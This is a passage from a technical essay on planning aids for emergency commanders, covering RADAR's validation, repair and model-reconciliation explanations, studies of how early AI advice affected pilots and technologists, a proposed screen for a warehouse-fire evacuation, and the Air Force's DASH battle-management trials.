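A **landmark** is something that every successful plan must bring about. RADAR finds landmarks by working backwards from the goal. Only the evacuation empties the flats, and it requires rescuers there, so "rescuers at the flats" is a landmark. Only one action gets them there, and it requires the central station to be on alert, so that is a landmark too. RADAR shows the list as soon as the commander picks her goal, which might have reminded her about the rescuers before she proposed anything. Some landmarks can be met in more than one way. In one of Vadlamudi and colleagues' scenarios, a small fire in a building requires either large engines or small ones, and RADAR lists both. This kind of list suits an expert because she can see what the plan must achieve and still choose how to achieve it.

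**Validation.** The software goes through her steps in order and checks that each step's preconditions hold at that point in the plan. The step that sends the engines passes. The evacuation fails because no rescuers are at the flats, and RADAR can report that reason.

**Repair.** RADAR can then add steps while keeping hers in their original order. It borrows a method from plan recognition, in which software infers a person's goal from their actions. It gives each of her steps a marker, such as "step 2 done", which only that step can make true and only after the marker before it. Once all the markers are part of the goal, the planner has to include every step of hers in her order and fill the gaps with other actions. Here it might return this plan, with its own additions highlighted:

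1. Send two large engines.
2. *Alert the central station.*
3. *Send six rescuers.*
4. Evacuate the flats.

**Suggestions.** If she had proposed only the engines, RADAR could have completed the plan with the other three steps. It can also calculate how much one of her choices adds to the plan's cost, $\Delta = C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the lowest-cost plan that includes her choice and $\pi$ is the lowest-cost plan without that requirement. Suppose she wants the engines to take a longer road, which raises the cost of sending them from 1 to 3. The whole plan then costs 7 instead of 5, so $\Delta$ is 2. RADAR can't determine whether she chose the longer road by mistake or to avoid the broken-down lorry. When she asks for an alternative plan, RADAR offers only the one with the lowest cost. Grover and colleagues were still exploring how to offer several different ones.

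**The smallest change that would make the goal possible.** Now suppose the central station has only four rescuers. No sequence of actions can reach the goal, and telling the commander only that would not help her much. RADAR builds a second version of the problem in which every resource is available, then searches for the fewest changes to the real situation that would make the goal reachable. Here it would find that she needs two more rescuers at the central station, which she could request from a neighbouring service.

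None of these aids accounts for time. RADAR's fire scenario is a classical planning problem, in which actions have costs but no start or end times, so the planner cannot check whether the plan fits into the twelve minutes before the fire arrives. Alerting the central station before sending the engines would get the rescuers moving sooner, but the planner ranks both orders equally because they cost the same. MAPGEN gave every activity a start and an end, so it could detect when one did not fit, and a planner for emergencies needs to do the same.

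### Whether a failed check should stop an order

In Vadlamudi and colleagues' small-fire scenario, the software stops the commander from dispatching large engines because too few are available. She has to request more before she can continue. The paper still calls the process controllable, on the grounds that she has authority over the choices at all times.

Six of the seven people surveyed about RADAR felt in control of the planning. Four wanted a failed check to block the plan, and the others wanted a warning they could ignore. Seven people are too few to settle the question, but the split is understandable. A block would stop the commander from evacuating flats that no rescuers had reached. It would also stop her from using the north road if the lorry had been towed away but the model hadn't been updated.

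The software should probably block only orders that nobody could carry out, such as sending an engine that doesn't exist, and warn about everything else. A commander should be able to override a warning in one step, since a long form would amount to a block. Some MAPGEN operators likewise wanted to work for a while with plans that broke a rule. Its developers had designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never got the chance to build it.

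### Letting the commander correct the software's facts

The commander and the software may both reason correctly and still disagree, because they start from different facts. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that the software should then tell her where her model differs from its own, because it can't explain its plan by reasoning from its own model alone. They call this model reconciliation, and define an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model that makes the software's plan optimal in that model.

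Write $M_H$ for the commander's model, $\pi^*$ for the software's plan and $E$ for the changes. The shortest complete explanation is the smallest $E$ for which

$$C(\pi^*, M_H + E) = C^*_{M_H + E}.$$

The left side is what the software's plan costs in her corrected model, and the right side is what the cheapest plan costs there.

Suppose the assistant proposes all five actions, but the commander thinks stations need no alert before they send anything. In her model, three actions are enough, so the five-action plan looks wasteful. If the assistant tells her only that the engines need an alert, her shortest plan grows to four actions and the assistant's still looks wasteful. If it tells her about both alerts, her shortest plan also has five actions, so the explanation has to include both corrections. It can leave out any other mistakes in her model that don't affect this plan, such as one about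 ambulances.

The commander doesn't have to accept the corrections. In a similar example from RADAR, she agrees that a fire chief must be told before rescuers leave but rejects the same rule for large engines, so RADAR drops that alert from the plan. When she asks for an explanation again, RADAR gives none because the two models no longer differ in any way that affects the plan.

This gives her final authority over the facts as well as the actions, which helps if she knows that the east crew is already waiting in its engines. But if she is wrong, the assistant will plan from her mistake and stop warning her about it. A cautious design would apply her correction to this fire only, keep the original rule on record and have the fire service review the disagreement afterwards.

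The software also needs an accurate model of the commander's beliefs before it can find the differences, which is a demanding assumption. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method that relaxes this assumption somewhat by producing one explanation to cover several possible models of the user. Such an explanation will often be longer, since it has to correct mistakes that a particular commander may not have made.

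Some evidence suggests that people find this kind of explanation natural. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up to Chakraborti and colleagues' paper, gave students a map and a plan and asked them to explain the plan to a teammate, to see whether they would do so by correcting the teammate's map. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* reports that studies with such maps found that people understood these explanations and thought them necessary. But reading a map in a quiet room is much easier than reading a list of corrections during a fire, so the results are little help in judging whether a commander would have time for them.

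### Short explanations and quick ones

Grover and colleagues describe four kinds of explanation, which differ in how many of the corrections they include.

| Explanation | What the commander reads | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the two models | Much of it has nothing to do with the plan |
| Plan patch | Only differences about actions in the plan | Quick to compute but often still too long |
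| Minimally complete | The fewest differences that justify the plan | Slow to compute, and may seem incomplete once she learns of other differences |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest differences that will still justify the plan whatever else she learns | Can be longer than the minimally complete one |

Short explanations take the computer longer to find because it has to search through combinations of corrections for the smallest one that works. RADAR uses minimally complete explanations, which Grover and colleagues present as a balance between computing time and the burden on the fire chief. But they call these explanations too slow for iPass, their system for planning university courses, and gave its users plan patches instead. The explanations seem unlikely to suit a commander with three minutes if they are too slow for a student with twenty.

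MAPGEN had the same problem on a real mission. When an activity would not fit, the software could list the conflicting constraints, but there were sometimes hundreds of them. Only the developers used these lists while building a plan, for debugging. According to Bresina and colleagues, the clearest lesson of the project was the need for better explanations, especially of why the planner could not do something.

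Bresina and Morris later found a way to shorten the lists by merging constraints that came from the same source. In one case, an operator's attempt to add a reading from an instrument on the rover's arm caused a conflict involving 49 constraints. Simplifying the model of the rover reduced these to 30, and merging reduced them to nine. The conflict arose because the planner had earlier put another instrument's work before a radio session with an orbiter, which left no room for the new reading. An operator who learns this can ask the planner to change the order. At the warehouse, a short explanation such as "the rescuers can't arrive before the fire" would be similarly useful.

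### Asking "why not this plan?"

A commander who already has a plan may only want to know what is wrong with it. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) extends RADAR so that she can enter all or part of her plan and ask why the software did not suggest it. The software then looks for the fewest corrections that show why her plan won't work.

In their example, the fire chief wants to do four things at a small fire:

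1. Send small engines.
2. Send large engines.
3. Post on social media.
4. Speak to the press.

In the software's model, the two kinds of engine can't go together, and the post rules out the press statement because reporters will pick up the news from the post. RADAR-X explains only the conflict between the post and the statement, since one conflict is enough to show that the plan is impossible. This keeps the explanation as short as possible, but the fire chief learns about the press conflict before the engine conflict, which probably matters more at a fire. A better rule might be to start with the conflict that could do the most harm.

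RADAR-X also treats her plan as a sign of what she wants, and it can revise the plan in three ways. The first is to find the valid plan that keeps as many of her steps as possible. In the example, this plan keeps the small engines and the press statement, although she might have cared more about the two steps it drops. The second is to show her each set of conflicting steps and let her choose which to give up. The third is to show her the largest combinations of her steps that would work and let her pick one. The last two leave the choice to her, but they take time to compute, which the researchers measured in seconds.

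| Task | Plan with one conflict | Plan with two conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the conflicting steps | 8.34 | 30.34 |
| Find the largest workable combinations | 9.12 | 29.16 |
| Explain why the plan is impossible | Not reported | 51.03 |

Valmeekam and colleagues, who had naval and space missions in mind, consider these times acceptable because people usually deliberate over such decisions. At the warehouse, an explanation followed by a revised plan would take about 81 of the 180 seconds the commander has to judge the evacuation. A faster computer would help, but the number of combinations to search doubles with each step she enters, from 16 for four steps to 1,024 for ten.

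The researchers also tested whether people ask this kind of question. They gave 35 students a simple delivery problem and withheld two facts, so that the software's suggestion looked invalid. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the software had not chosen their plan and 20 asked why it had chosen its own. Students who asked about their own plan received one missing fact and could then ask for the other, and 83 percent of those who received both accepted the suggestion. Students who asked about the software's plan received both facts at once, and 42 percent accepted it.

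Giving people one fact at a time may therefore help them follow an explanation. But the students chose their own question, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A form of explanation that makes people more willing to accept a plan is also helpful only if they can still reject a bad one, and the experiment could not test this because the software's plan was right every time.

### How much of the work RADAR automates

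Grover and colleagues place RADAR on the ten-level scale separately for each of the four stages of work.

| Stage | Level | What RADAR does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 7 | Keeps track of resources and shows them |
| Analysing it | 5 to 7 | Shows landmarks unasked (7), but changes the model only if the commander approves (5) |
| Selecting a decision | 3 to 4 | Repairs her plan or suggests steps when she asks |
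| Carrying it out | 1 | Nothing |

The first of these levels is mostly an intention, because the version the researchers describe had no connection to any data source. They assumed instead that it would have up-to-date information about resources and roads, which is a large assumption for a fire.

Execution is also at level 1 partly because RADAR had no link to outside services through which to send an order. The researchers suggest that a later version could alert police and fire stations by itself and go as high as level 6. It makes sense to consider automating those alerts, but not the evacuation of residents.

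### What students did with the software

Grover, Sengupta and colleagues point out in *iPass* that researchers had described planning aids in detail without testing whether the aids help anyone. Fire chiefs are hard to recruit for such tests. Grover and colleagues decided against training novices to stand in for them, because it would be expensive and the novices would still not behave like experts. Instead, they asked students to plan a graduate degree, a task whose experts were easy to find.

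A valid plan had to contain 30 credits, put certain required courses first, include three courses in a specialism and name a supervisor from the same field. Each student had 20 minutes to make a plan and then made a second one for a different starting situation. The researchers analysed results from 56 students, with 13 to 15 in each of four conditions. One group had no support beyond a button that showed whether the finished plan was valid. A second group also had validation, which identified the specific error. A third had suggestions and explanations, and a fourth had all three.

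Only the group with all the support features was significantly faster than the group without support. Neither validation nor suggestions alone made a significant difference, and people with both were not significantly faster than people with only one. With about 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The recorded times also included filling in a feedback form, so they only roughly measure planning time.

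Students with access to suggestions asked for them about four times while making the first plan, and then deleted and replaced many of the steps. The planner had the degree rules but not the students' course preferences, much as MAPGEN lacked some of its operators' preferences. Students who could get suggestions were still the most satisfied with their final plans, so a draft may be useful even if the person rewrites much of it.

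Students rarely opened the explanations, averaging 0.14 uses in the group with suggestions alone and 0.91 in the group with everything. This is weak evidence against explanations in general, because iPass assumed that every student knew nothing about the rules and offered the longer plan patches. In their comments, students preferred validation to suggestions because it showed them exactly what was wrong when they were stuck, but the difference was not statistically significant.

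The study cannot show that RADAR would help at a fire. A student who picks the wrong course can change it next term, and the students worked at a desk for twenty minutes, while a fire commander may have three minutes and a radio. The eighteen students who had submitted a degree plan before were not significantly faster than the rest, so the study also provides little evidence about how the aids affect real experts. The researchers did not plant bad suggestions to see whether students would catch them, which would have been the most useful test of the value of human approval.

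### What language models change

RADAR, RADAR-X and iPass all need a model written in a formal planning language, and Vadlamudi and colleagues did not settle where such models would come from. Language models of 2025 and 2026 can do much of the writing. They can draft actions and preconditions from a fire service's manuals, and they can turn a radio message about a lorry blocking the north road into a new fact, even if nobody considered blocked roads when building the system. But a mistake in the draft affects every later check. If the language model omits the rule that an evacuation needs rescuers, validation will pass a plan in which the commander forgot them. Officers should therefore review the general rules before any fire. During a fire, the system should show each added fact on the screen so that the commander can reject it, as RADAR does with its corrections.

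Language models also let the commander speak normally. RADAR-X had a speech panel, but it required complete action names in a fixed form of question, which is impractical at a fire. A language model can work from "get them out, but not by the north road". It can also misinterpret her, for example by confusing "keep the north road clear" with "the north road's clear", which should lead to opposite plans. RADAR-X repeated the words it recognized and required confirmation before changing the plan. A planner that uses a language model should do the same, at least for actions that are hard to reverse.

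The biggest change is that a language model can propose a plan without any formal model. It might suggest the rope to the commander on the overpass, although no modeller had listed rope as a rescue tool. It could also take account of preferences she has mentioned in passing, so she might delete fewer steps. But a fluent plan may still omit a precondition, and RADAR's validation is a good remedy for that. A separate program can check the language model's draft against the approved rules and return it for revision if it fails, before the commander sees it. Asking the language model to check its own plan is a weaker safeguard, because it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

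Explanations need the same separation. Model reconciliation calculates its corrections, so the commander can rely on them to explain the plan as long as both models are accurate. A language model's explanation may be easier to read but have little to do with how the model arrived at the plan. It would be safer to use the language model only to put the calculated corrections into plain words.

Finally, a language model that works as an agent can send messages and operate other software, so it could dispatch an engine rather than only suggest one. A designer now has to withhold that access to keep execution at level 1, or grant it action by action, following the authority table, to allow a higher level for some actions.

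## Presenting a plan so that it can be judged in the time available

The commander at the warehouse has about three minutes to judge the software's evacuation plan, which she will read on one screen. The designer of that screen decides when the plan appears, whether alternatives appear with it, and which facts she can see without asking for them. In experiments with pilots and laboratory technologists, choices like these changed what people decided and how many mistakes they made.

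### What early advice did to airline pilots

Layton, Smith and McCoy asked 30 airline pilots to reroute four flights around bad weather (*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, 1994). All the pilots had the same maps of storms and winds. Ten had to sketch a new route by clicking waypoints one by one, while the program worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the program also showed them its own suggested route at the start.

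| Flight from | What the pilots did | Sketching only | Could request a route | Shown a route unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | Took the program's route, close to a storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Oakland | Missed the faster route north of the storm | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cheyenne | Took the program's poor route between two storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The researchers chose the weather for the Cheyenne flight so that the program's advice would be poor. The program treated the forecast as certain and by default suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge.

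The four pilots who took this route after the program showed it unasked seem to have thought about their choice. Nine of the ten pilots in that group worked out at least two different kinds of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them considered a western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence over its last third. They then fell back on the route the program had suggested early, without asking what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

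On the Portland flight, the pilots who sketched had to choose a waypoint near the storm, so they zoomed in on the area where a forecast error would matter. Six of the ten then flew further north in case the storm moved. Most of the others looked at the program's route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. Both choices were reasonable that day, but on the Cheyenne flight pilots needed to look closely.

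Sketching could also lead to inefficient routes. On the Oakland flight, four sketchers went south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of them had never opened the wind map. On the Cheyenne flight, one sketcher went around the entire storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

So early advice prevented some small losses and contributed to some potentially large ones. Let $b$ be the chance that a suggestion is bad. Compared with sketching, showing a route unasked reduced slow choices by 40 percentage points when the advice was good and increased poor choices by 30 points when it was bad. If these differences held generally, early advice would be better when

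$$0.4\,(1-b)\,L_{\text{slow}} > 0.3\,b\,L_{\text{poor}},$$

where $L_{\text{slow}}$ and $L_{\text{poor}}$ are the losses from a slow plan and a poor one. If one suggestion in five is bad, early advice is better unless a poor plan does more than about five times as much harm as a slow one. For an airliner, flying between two severe storms is probably far more than five times as bad as arriving eight minutes late. At the warehouse, a slow plan can also kill people, so the case for early advice is stronger.

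These inputs are rough. With ten pilots in each group, a gap as large as four against one would appear about 30 percent of the time if the designs made no difference. The result on the Portland flight is statistically much stronger, but it concerns caution, not bad decisions. Later work supports the same conclusion. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reports on 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, and concludes that an early suggestion affects both how people assess the situation and which option they choose. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study with 450 participants that also linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions.

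### Criticism of the person's own answer

Software can also wait until the person has started on an answer and then criticise it. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, compared this with ordinary assistance in a pilot study that apparently dates from the 1990s. Thirty-two certified medical technologists had to identify the antibodies in patients' blood. One version of the software completed parts of the analysis when asked, while the other checked the technologists' own analysis and pointed out problems. Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the first version than with the second.

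An earlier paper by the same group, *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), compared working with a critic to working without software. Technologists misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases with the critic, so its advantage over the other version wasn't just that it did less harm.

*Critiquing* (1996), a dissertation on software for doctors treating severe injuries, argues that criticism suits urgent work particularly well. The program, TraumaTIQ, evaluates the doctor's proposed plan and is meant to raise objections before a problem occurs, even with only partial information. Its assessments agreed with those of expert judges to a statistically significant degree. This suggests that the objections were sensible, but doesn't show that doctors under time pressure made better decisions because of them. Criticism might still be less useful to someone with three minutes than it is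 in laboratory work such as identifying antibodies.

A critic also needs a plan to criticise, so it would have been little use to the officers at the pumping station. A designer therefore needs to give the commander a chance to form her own plan, and to provide help without delay if she can't.

The warehouse timetable already contains such a chance, and using it doesn't delay the evacuation. After the sensors confirm that the wind has turned, the assistant needs half a minute to compute a plan, and the screen can show the fire, the wind and the forecast with no proposal while it does. If she says "get them out by the south road", the assistant can check her plan, as RADAR would. If she hasn't said anything when the half minute is up, the assistant's plan appears.

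With a faster planner, the designer would have to decide whether to hold back a finished plan. A ten-second delay might be worthwhile for the evacuation, which has two minutes of slack, but it would not be for the large engines, which have none.

### Advice when time is short

Having time to observe the situation before receiving an AI's advice seems to matter more under time pressure. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States and reviews earlier experiments on working with AI when time is short. In those experiments, people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to observe beforehand. When they had enough time after the advice arrived, they evaluated it better and were less likely to follow it blindly.

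Hou and colleagues also describe a simulated heart emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. A commander under stress may likewise cope better with a screen she has practised on, where the deadline is always in the same corner, than with one that rearranges itself to suit the incident.

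Two experiments from 2026 show in more detail how people use AI advice during a task. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, tracked the eye movements of 13 people from a university as they searched a simulated building for victims. Each person played three rounds of up to 15 minutes, two with a language model giving directions and one without. Pressing a key brought up a recommendation in a chat window and revealed the victims' health for five seconds. Players gained 10 points for rescuing a living victim, lost 10 for picking up a decoy, and lost 20 for picking up a dead victim.

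With the language model, players scored more points and rescued more victims per step, but they did not rescue significantly more victims in total. The extra points probably came mostly from avoiding decoys and dead victims. Players also spent less time looking at the building and more at the chat. Oveisi and Manjunatha divided them into "experts" and "novices", and the experts' attention to the building fell by about 60 percent less than the novices'. The researchers think the experts were checking the advice against what they could see.

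That is plausible, but looking at a map doesn't prove that someone is checking it. The experts were the participants who did best in tests of following moving objects and spotting a shape among similar ones, not rescuers. The language model also gave players health readings they couldn't otherwise get, and some of the improvement may have come from those alone. The experiment included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether the experts' extra attention would have caught any.

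The shift in gaze is still a good reason not to put the plan in a separate chat window. If the evacuation route is drawn on the same map as the fire, the commander reads the advice where she might also see what is wrong with it. The experiment is less useful for deciding how long the advice should be. The model could give one sentence or a briefing of three or four, but the reported analysis only compares guidance with no guidance.

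In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied what people change after a plan fails. Their analysis covers 26 video game players, each of whom commanded five aircraft in six naval battles. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Each battle had up to seven turns, and players had 30 seconds per turn to decide while the game kept running.

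The defence adviser tended to launch aircraft immediately and in batches. Players generally scored better if they launched defenders later and gradually, while the timing of the attack mattered less. But after a bad result, players often delayed the attack and kept the same approach to defence. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong part of the plan and the wrong adviser.

They inferred this from the players' moves and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players described the advisers' mistakes. A player who delayed the attack may have been trying to keep aircraft in reserve for defence, a reasonable idea even if it didn't work. Since every player had two advisers and 30 seconds, the study also can't show whether one adviser or more time would have helped. The display may also have contributed, because the final message reported every defeat, narrow or crushing,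 as a score of zero.

A commander with several forecasts and recommendations could make a similar mistake. Suppose the evacuation goes slowly because the road report was wrong. If the screen showed her only a finished plan, she might blame the accurate fire forecast and ignore it for the rest of the night. The assistant should therefore let her see the source of each important fact with one press, and when something goes wrong, it should show her which fact was wrong.

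### One plan, several plans or a shared draft

Experienced commanders seldom compare options, which is a reason to show them only one plan. The Cheyenne flight is a warning against this, because people can accept a plan by default when they see no serious alternative. People and software could instead work on a shared draft.

*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of approval and joint planning during a simulated chemical spill that caused casualties in a city. According to the paper, the decision makers were six people with experience in fields such as emergency response and chemical engineering, who worked in teams of three with five AI agents. In the approval arrangement, the agents produced a complete plan that the incident commander could only accept or reject. If she rejected it, they had to start again. In joint planning,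 people and agents shared a picture of the situation, divided the tasks and could take over work from each other.

| Arrangement | Simulated casualties | Minutes to contain a spill | Resources wrongly assigned | Mental load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 185.4 | 55.2 | 8.1% | 68.3 |
| AI alone | 240.1 | 24.1 | 42.5% | Not applicable |
| Accept or reject | 112.9 | 41.8 | 19.3% | 81.2 |
| Joint planning | 31.5 | 29.5 | 5.2% | 24.7 |

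The paper also describes a second explosion 28 minutes into the exercise. In the accept-or-reject arrangement, the agents took four minutes to write a new 25-step plan. The commander was busy and didn't understand why the strategy had changed, so she rejected the plan, and the response stalled for eight minutes. With joint planning, she approved a plan two minutes after the explosion because it showed that her own chemical specialist had already checked it.

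The paper's account of what can go wrong when a person can only accept or reject a plan is believable, but its figures deserve very little weight. One person judged the plan in the accept-or-reject arrangement, while three shared the work in joint planning, so the extra people could explain much of the gain. The averages come from 20 runs of each arrangement. With only six participants, each person would have had to do about 30 hour-long runs, and the paper does not discuss what they learned from the repetition. It also still calls its timeline chart a placeholder, and it cites the same reference for how agents model each other's beliefs and for a method of training models across many devices.

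Even at face value, the results don't show that a shared draft is enough. Casualties rose to 119.5 when the researchers removed the agents' explanations from joint planning, slightly more than in the accept-or-reject condition, and to 142.8 when a chat log replaced the shared picture of the situation. The results of Melih and colleagues therefore give designers more reason to show the commander why a plan makes sense, and who has checked it, than to have her write it jointly with the software during a fire.

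Layton and colleagues suggest showing the best plan of each kind, such as one route north of a storm and one south of it. Choosing between them would make the user look at the facts that separate them. They didn't test this idea, and they warn that people may consider only the options on the screen and miss a better one.

The pilots' fourth flight, from Albuquerque, gives another reason to show an alternative. A storm was drifting slowly north-east. Seventeen pilots flew north of it to save time and fuel, ten flew south for safety, and three kept to the original route. The southern route took about three minutes longer and used about 2 percent more fuel. Layton and colleagues think there was no objective way to say who was right, since the pilots differed in how much risk they would accept. A program that shows only one route decides for the pilots how much risk to accept to save time and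 fuel.

At the warehouse, it seems best to show one plan in full and one alternative in a single line. The alternative should differ from the main plan where that plan is most likely to be wrong. If the weak point is the north road, the most useful alternative goes south, even if three other northern plans would score better. The commander should be able to switch with one press, because she won't have time to rebuild the plan.

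### Which facts to show

The time a reading was taken can mislead unless the commander also knows how quickly the thing it measures changes. If changes happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that at least one has happened since a report of age $a$ is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda a}.$$

Suppose that, on average, the wind at the warehouse shifts every ten minutes and the north road switches between blocked and clear every sixty hours. A ten-minute-old wind reading has a 63 percent chance of being out of date, but a six-hour-old road report has only a 10 percent chance. It would be better for a screen to mark each fact when its chance of being out of date becomes high enough to matter. Marking everything older than five minutes in red would draw equal attention to the wind reading and the road report.

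Forecasts need to look different from observations. Some pilots in the flight-planning experiment used the forecast weather to plan the first part of the flight, although they were about to fly through the current weather, apparently because they didn't realise which map they were looking at. Layton and colleagues conclude that a label on the display isn't enough and that the difference has to be obvious. The assistant might draw the fire's present edge as a solid line and its predicted edge as a hatched band, and never show the prediction alone.

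A plan also depends on far more assumptions than anyone can read in a few seconds. The assistant could rank them by the chance that each is wrong, multiplied by the harm if it is. Suppose the road report has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and sending residents up a blocked road would lose 400 points. That assumption scores 40. If there is a 1 percent chance that too few firefighters are at the flats, and the shortage would leave people inside and lose 800 points, that assumption scores 8. The assistant would show the commander the road assumption and probably leave out the one about firefighters. An assumption that nobody can check before the deadline should also rank lower, unless knowing about it would make the commander prefer another plan.

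This ranking can't include a fact that nobody put into the model. The fire service should therefore keep a short list of questions for each type of action, such as whether any residents can't use the stairs. A separate program should show which questions the plan doesn't answer. If a language model drafted the plan, that model's summary is a poor substitute for this list.

Information behind a menu is easily missed. The wind map was available to all the pilots, but the three sketchers who never opened it didn't know about the headwinds. Some pilots who looked at wind charts couldn't tell how strong the wind was or which way it blew. The screen should therefore show what a fact means for the decision. During a fire, for example, "South road: two minutes slower" is more useful than a map of distances.

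### The last useful moment and the cost of waiting

The most prominent clock should count down to the end of the time budget, not to the fire's arrival. This deadline is uncertain because the three forecasts give different arrival times. Suppose the fire has a 25% chance of arriving in nine minutes, a 50% chance in twelve and a 25% chance in fifteen. The plan appears one and a half minutes after the wind turns.

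| When she orders the evacuation, after the plan appears | Chance that the order is too late |
|---|---|
| Within 0:30 | 0% |
| Between 0:30 and 3:30 | 25% |
| Between 3:30 and 6:30 | 75% |
| After 6:30 | 100% |

The risk of being too late rises in steps. In this model, going from 0:25 to 0:35 adds a 25 percent chance of being too late, while going from one minute to three adds nothing. Real forecasts would blur the steps, but the screen should still show both 0:30 and 3:30. The commander can then see that she should say so immediately if she already agrees with the plan, and that she has about three minutes to settle a serious doubt if she accepts the 25 percent risk. The authority table applies the same tradeoff, giving her two minutes before the request passes to the officer at the flats.

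Each plan has its own deadline. If the south road takes two minutes longer than the north road, the commander has to order that route two minutes sooner, within 90 seconds. It may expire while she is still considering the north road, and the system should then remove it from the screen so that she doesn't choose it too late.

She also needs to know how long she can change her mind after giving the order. Until the first residents leave the building, the officer at the flats can hold them in the stairwell fairly easily. Once they are on the road in the dark, calling them back may be more dangerous than letting them continue.

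### A screen for the warehouse fire

The screen below appears when the plan is ready. For the half minute before that, the display shows only the map, with the fire and the wind. The commander can choose among her options by pressing one of three large buttons or by voice.

| On the screen | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Evacuate the flats by the north road" | She can start imagining the plan at once, as she would her own. |
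| "Order within 3:30; 0:30 if the fire is early" | She sees the last useful moment and the risk of using all of it. |
| A map with the route, the fire's present edge as a solid line and the forecast as a hatched band | She reads the advice in the place where she could notice a problem, and can't confuse the forecast with the present. |
| "Check north road: last report 6 hours old" | This is the assumption most likely to cause serious harm, and she may know about the broken-down lorry. |
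| "Unknown: residents who cannot use stairs" | The plan leaves this out, and she can ask the officer at the flats. |
| "South road: order within 1:30" | The alternative avoids the plan's weakest point, and its deadline comes sooner. |
| "Expect first residents outside in 2 minutes" | If nobody has come out by then, she knows that something is wrong. It is also how long she can easily stop the evacuation. |
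| "Already sent: two large engines" | She needs to know what the assistant has told other people before she gives orders that might conflict. |
| "No answer: flats officer decides in 2:00" | She knows what her silence will do. |
| Buttons: "North", "South", "Keep inside" | She can correct the plan in one step, and the third button makes clear that refusing to evacuate is also a decision about the residents. |

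At four words a second, an ordinary speed for silent reading, she needs about 15 seconds to read the 58 words, leaving five of her 20 seconds for the map. A tired commander in smoke and noise will be slower, so the designer should time real commanders and cut lines if they need more than 20 seconds. The designer could cut the line about the engines first, because the map can show them moving. The road warning should be among the last lines cut, because without it she has little reason to question a plan that looks complete.

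The screen leaves out the assistant's overall confidence in the plan. She couldn't tell from "87 percent confident" whether the doubt concerned the wind, the road or the residents, so she wouldn't know what to check. The screen also leaves out the full explanation, which she can open if she has time. If she corrects a fact, for example by saying "north road blocked", the assistant should immediately remove the northern plan and show the southern one with whatever time remains, even if it hasn't finished looking for a better one.

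## Measuring whether human review improves what is carried out

Even with a good screen, the commander may approve a bad plan or reject a good one. Whether her review helps on balance depends on how often she makes each mistake and how good the replacement is when she rejects a plan. Since 2025, the US Air Force has run trials that give rough values for some of these quantities.

### The Air Force's planning trials

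The trials are called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, work through simulated combat in Las Vegas, while programmers from several companies and the Air Force spend about two weeks building software to help them. The Air Force team that develops the service's battle management system leads the trials with a training squadron and the Air Force Research Laboratory, so the organisation that wants the software also tests it.

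In the first trial, in April 2025, the crews did the exercise without AI and then repeated it with AI on a similar scenario. They produced three times as many valid solutions with AI, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of that gain may have come from practice.

The DASH-2 experiment in July 2025 involved choosing the best available weapon for a target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, an official release by Henley, reports that the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than the human teams, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need at least 100 hours to check one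 company's output. In practice people see only the top of a ranked list, so a test should measure how often the top-ranked plans are valid rather than the average validity of all plans.

Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team that led the trial, called the errors subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

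DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the software had to build whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. The best system took under a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The human crews took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were valid.

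The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The official release doesn't name the judges or give their criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

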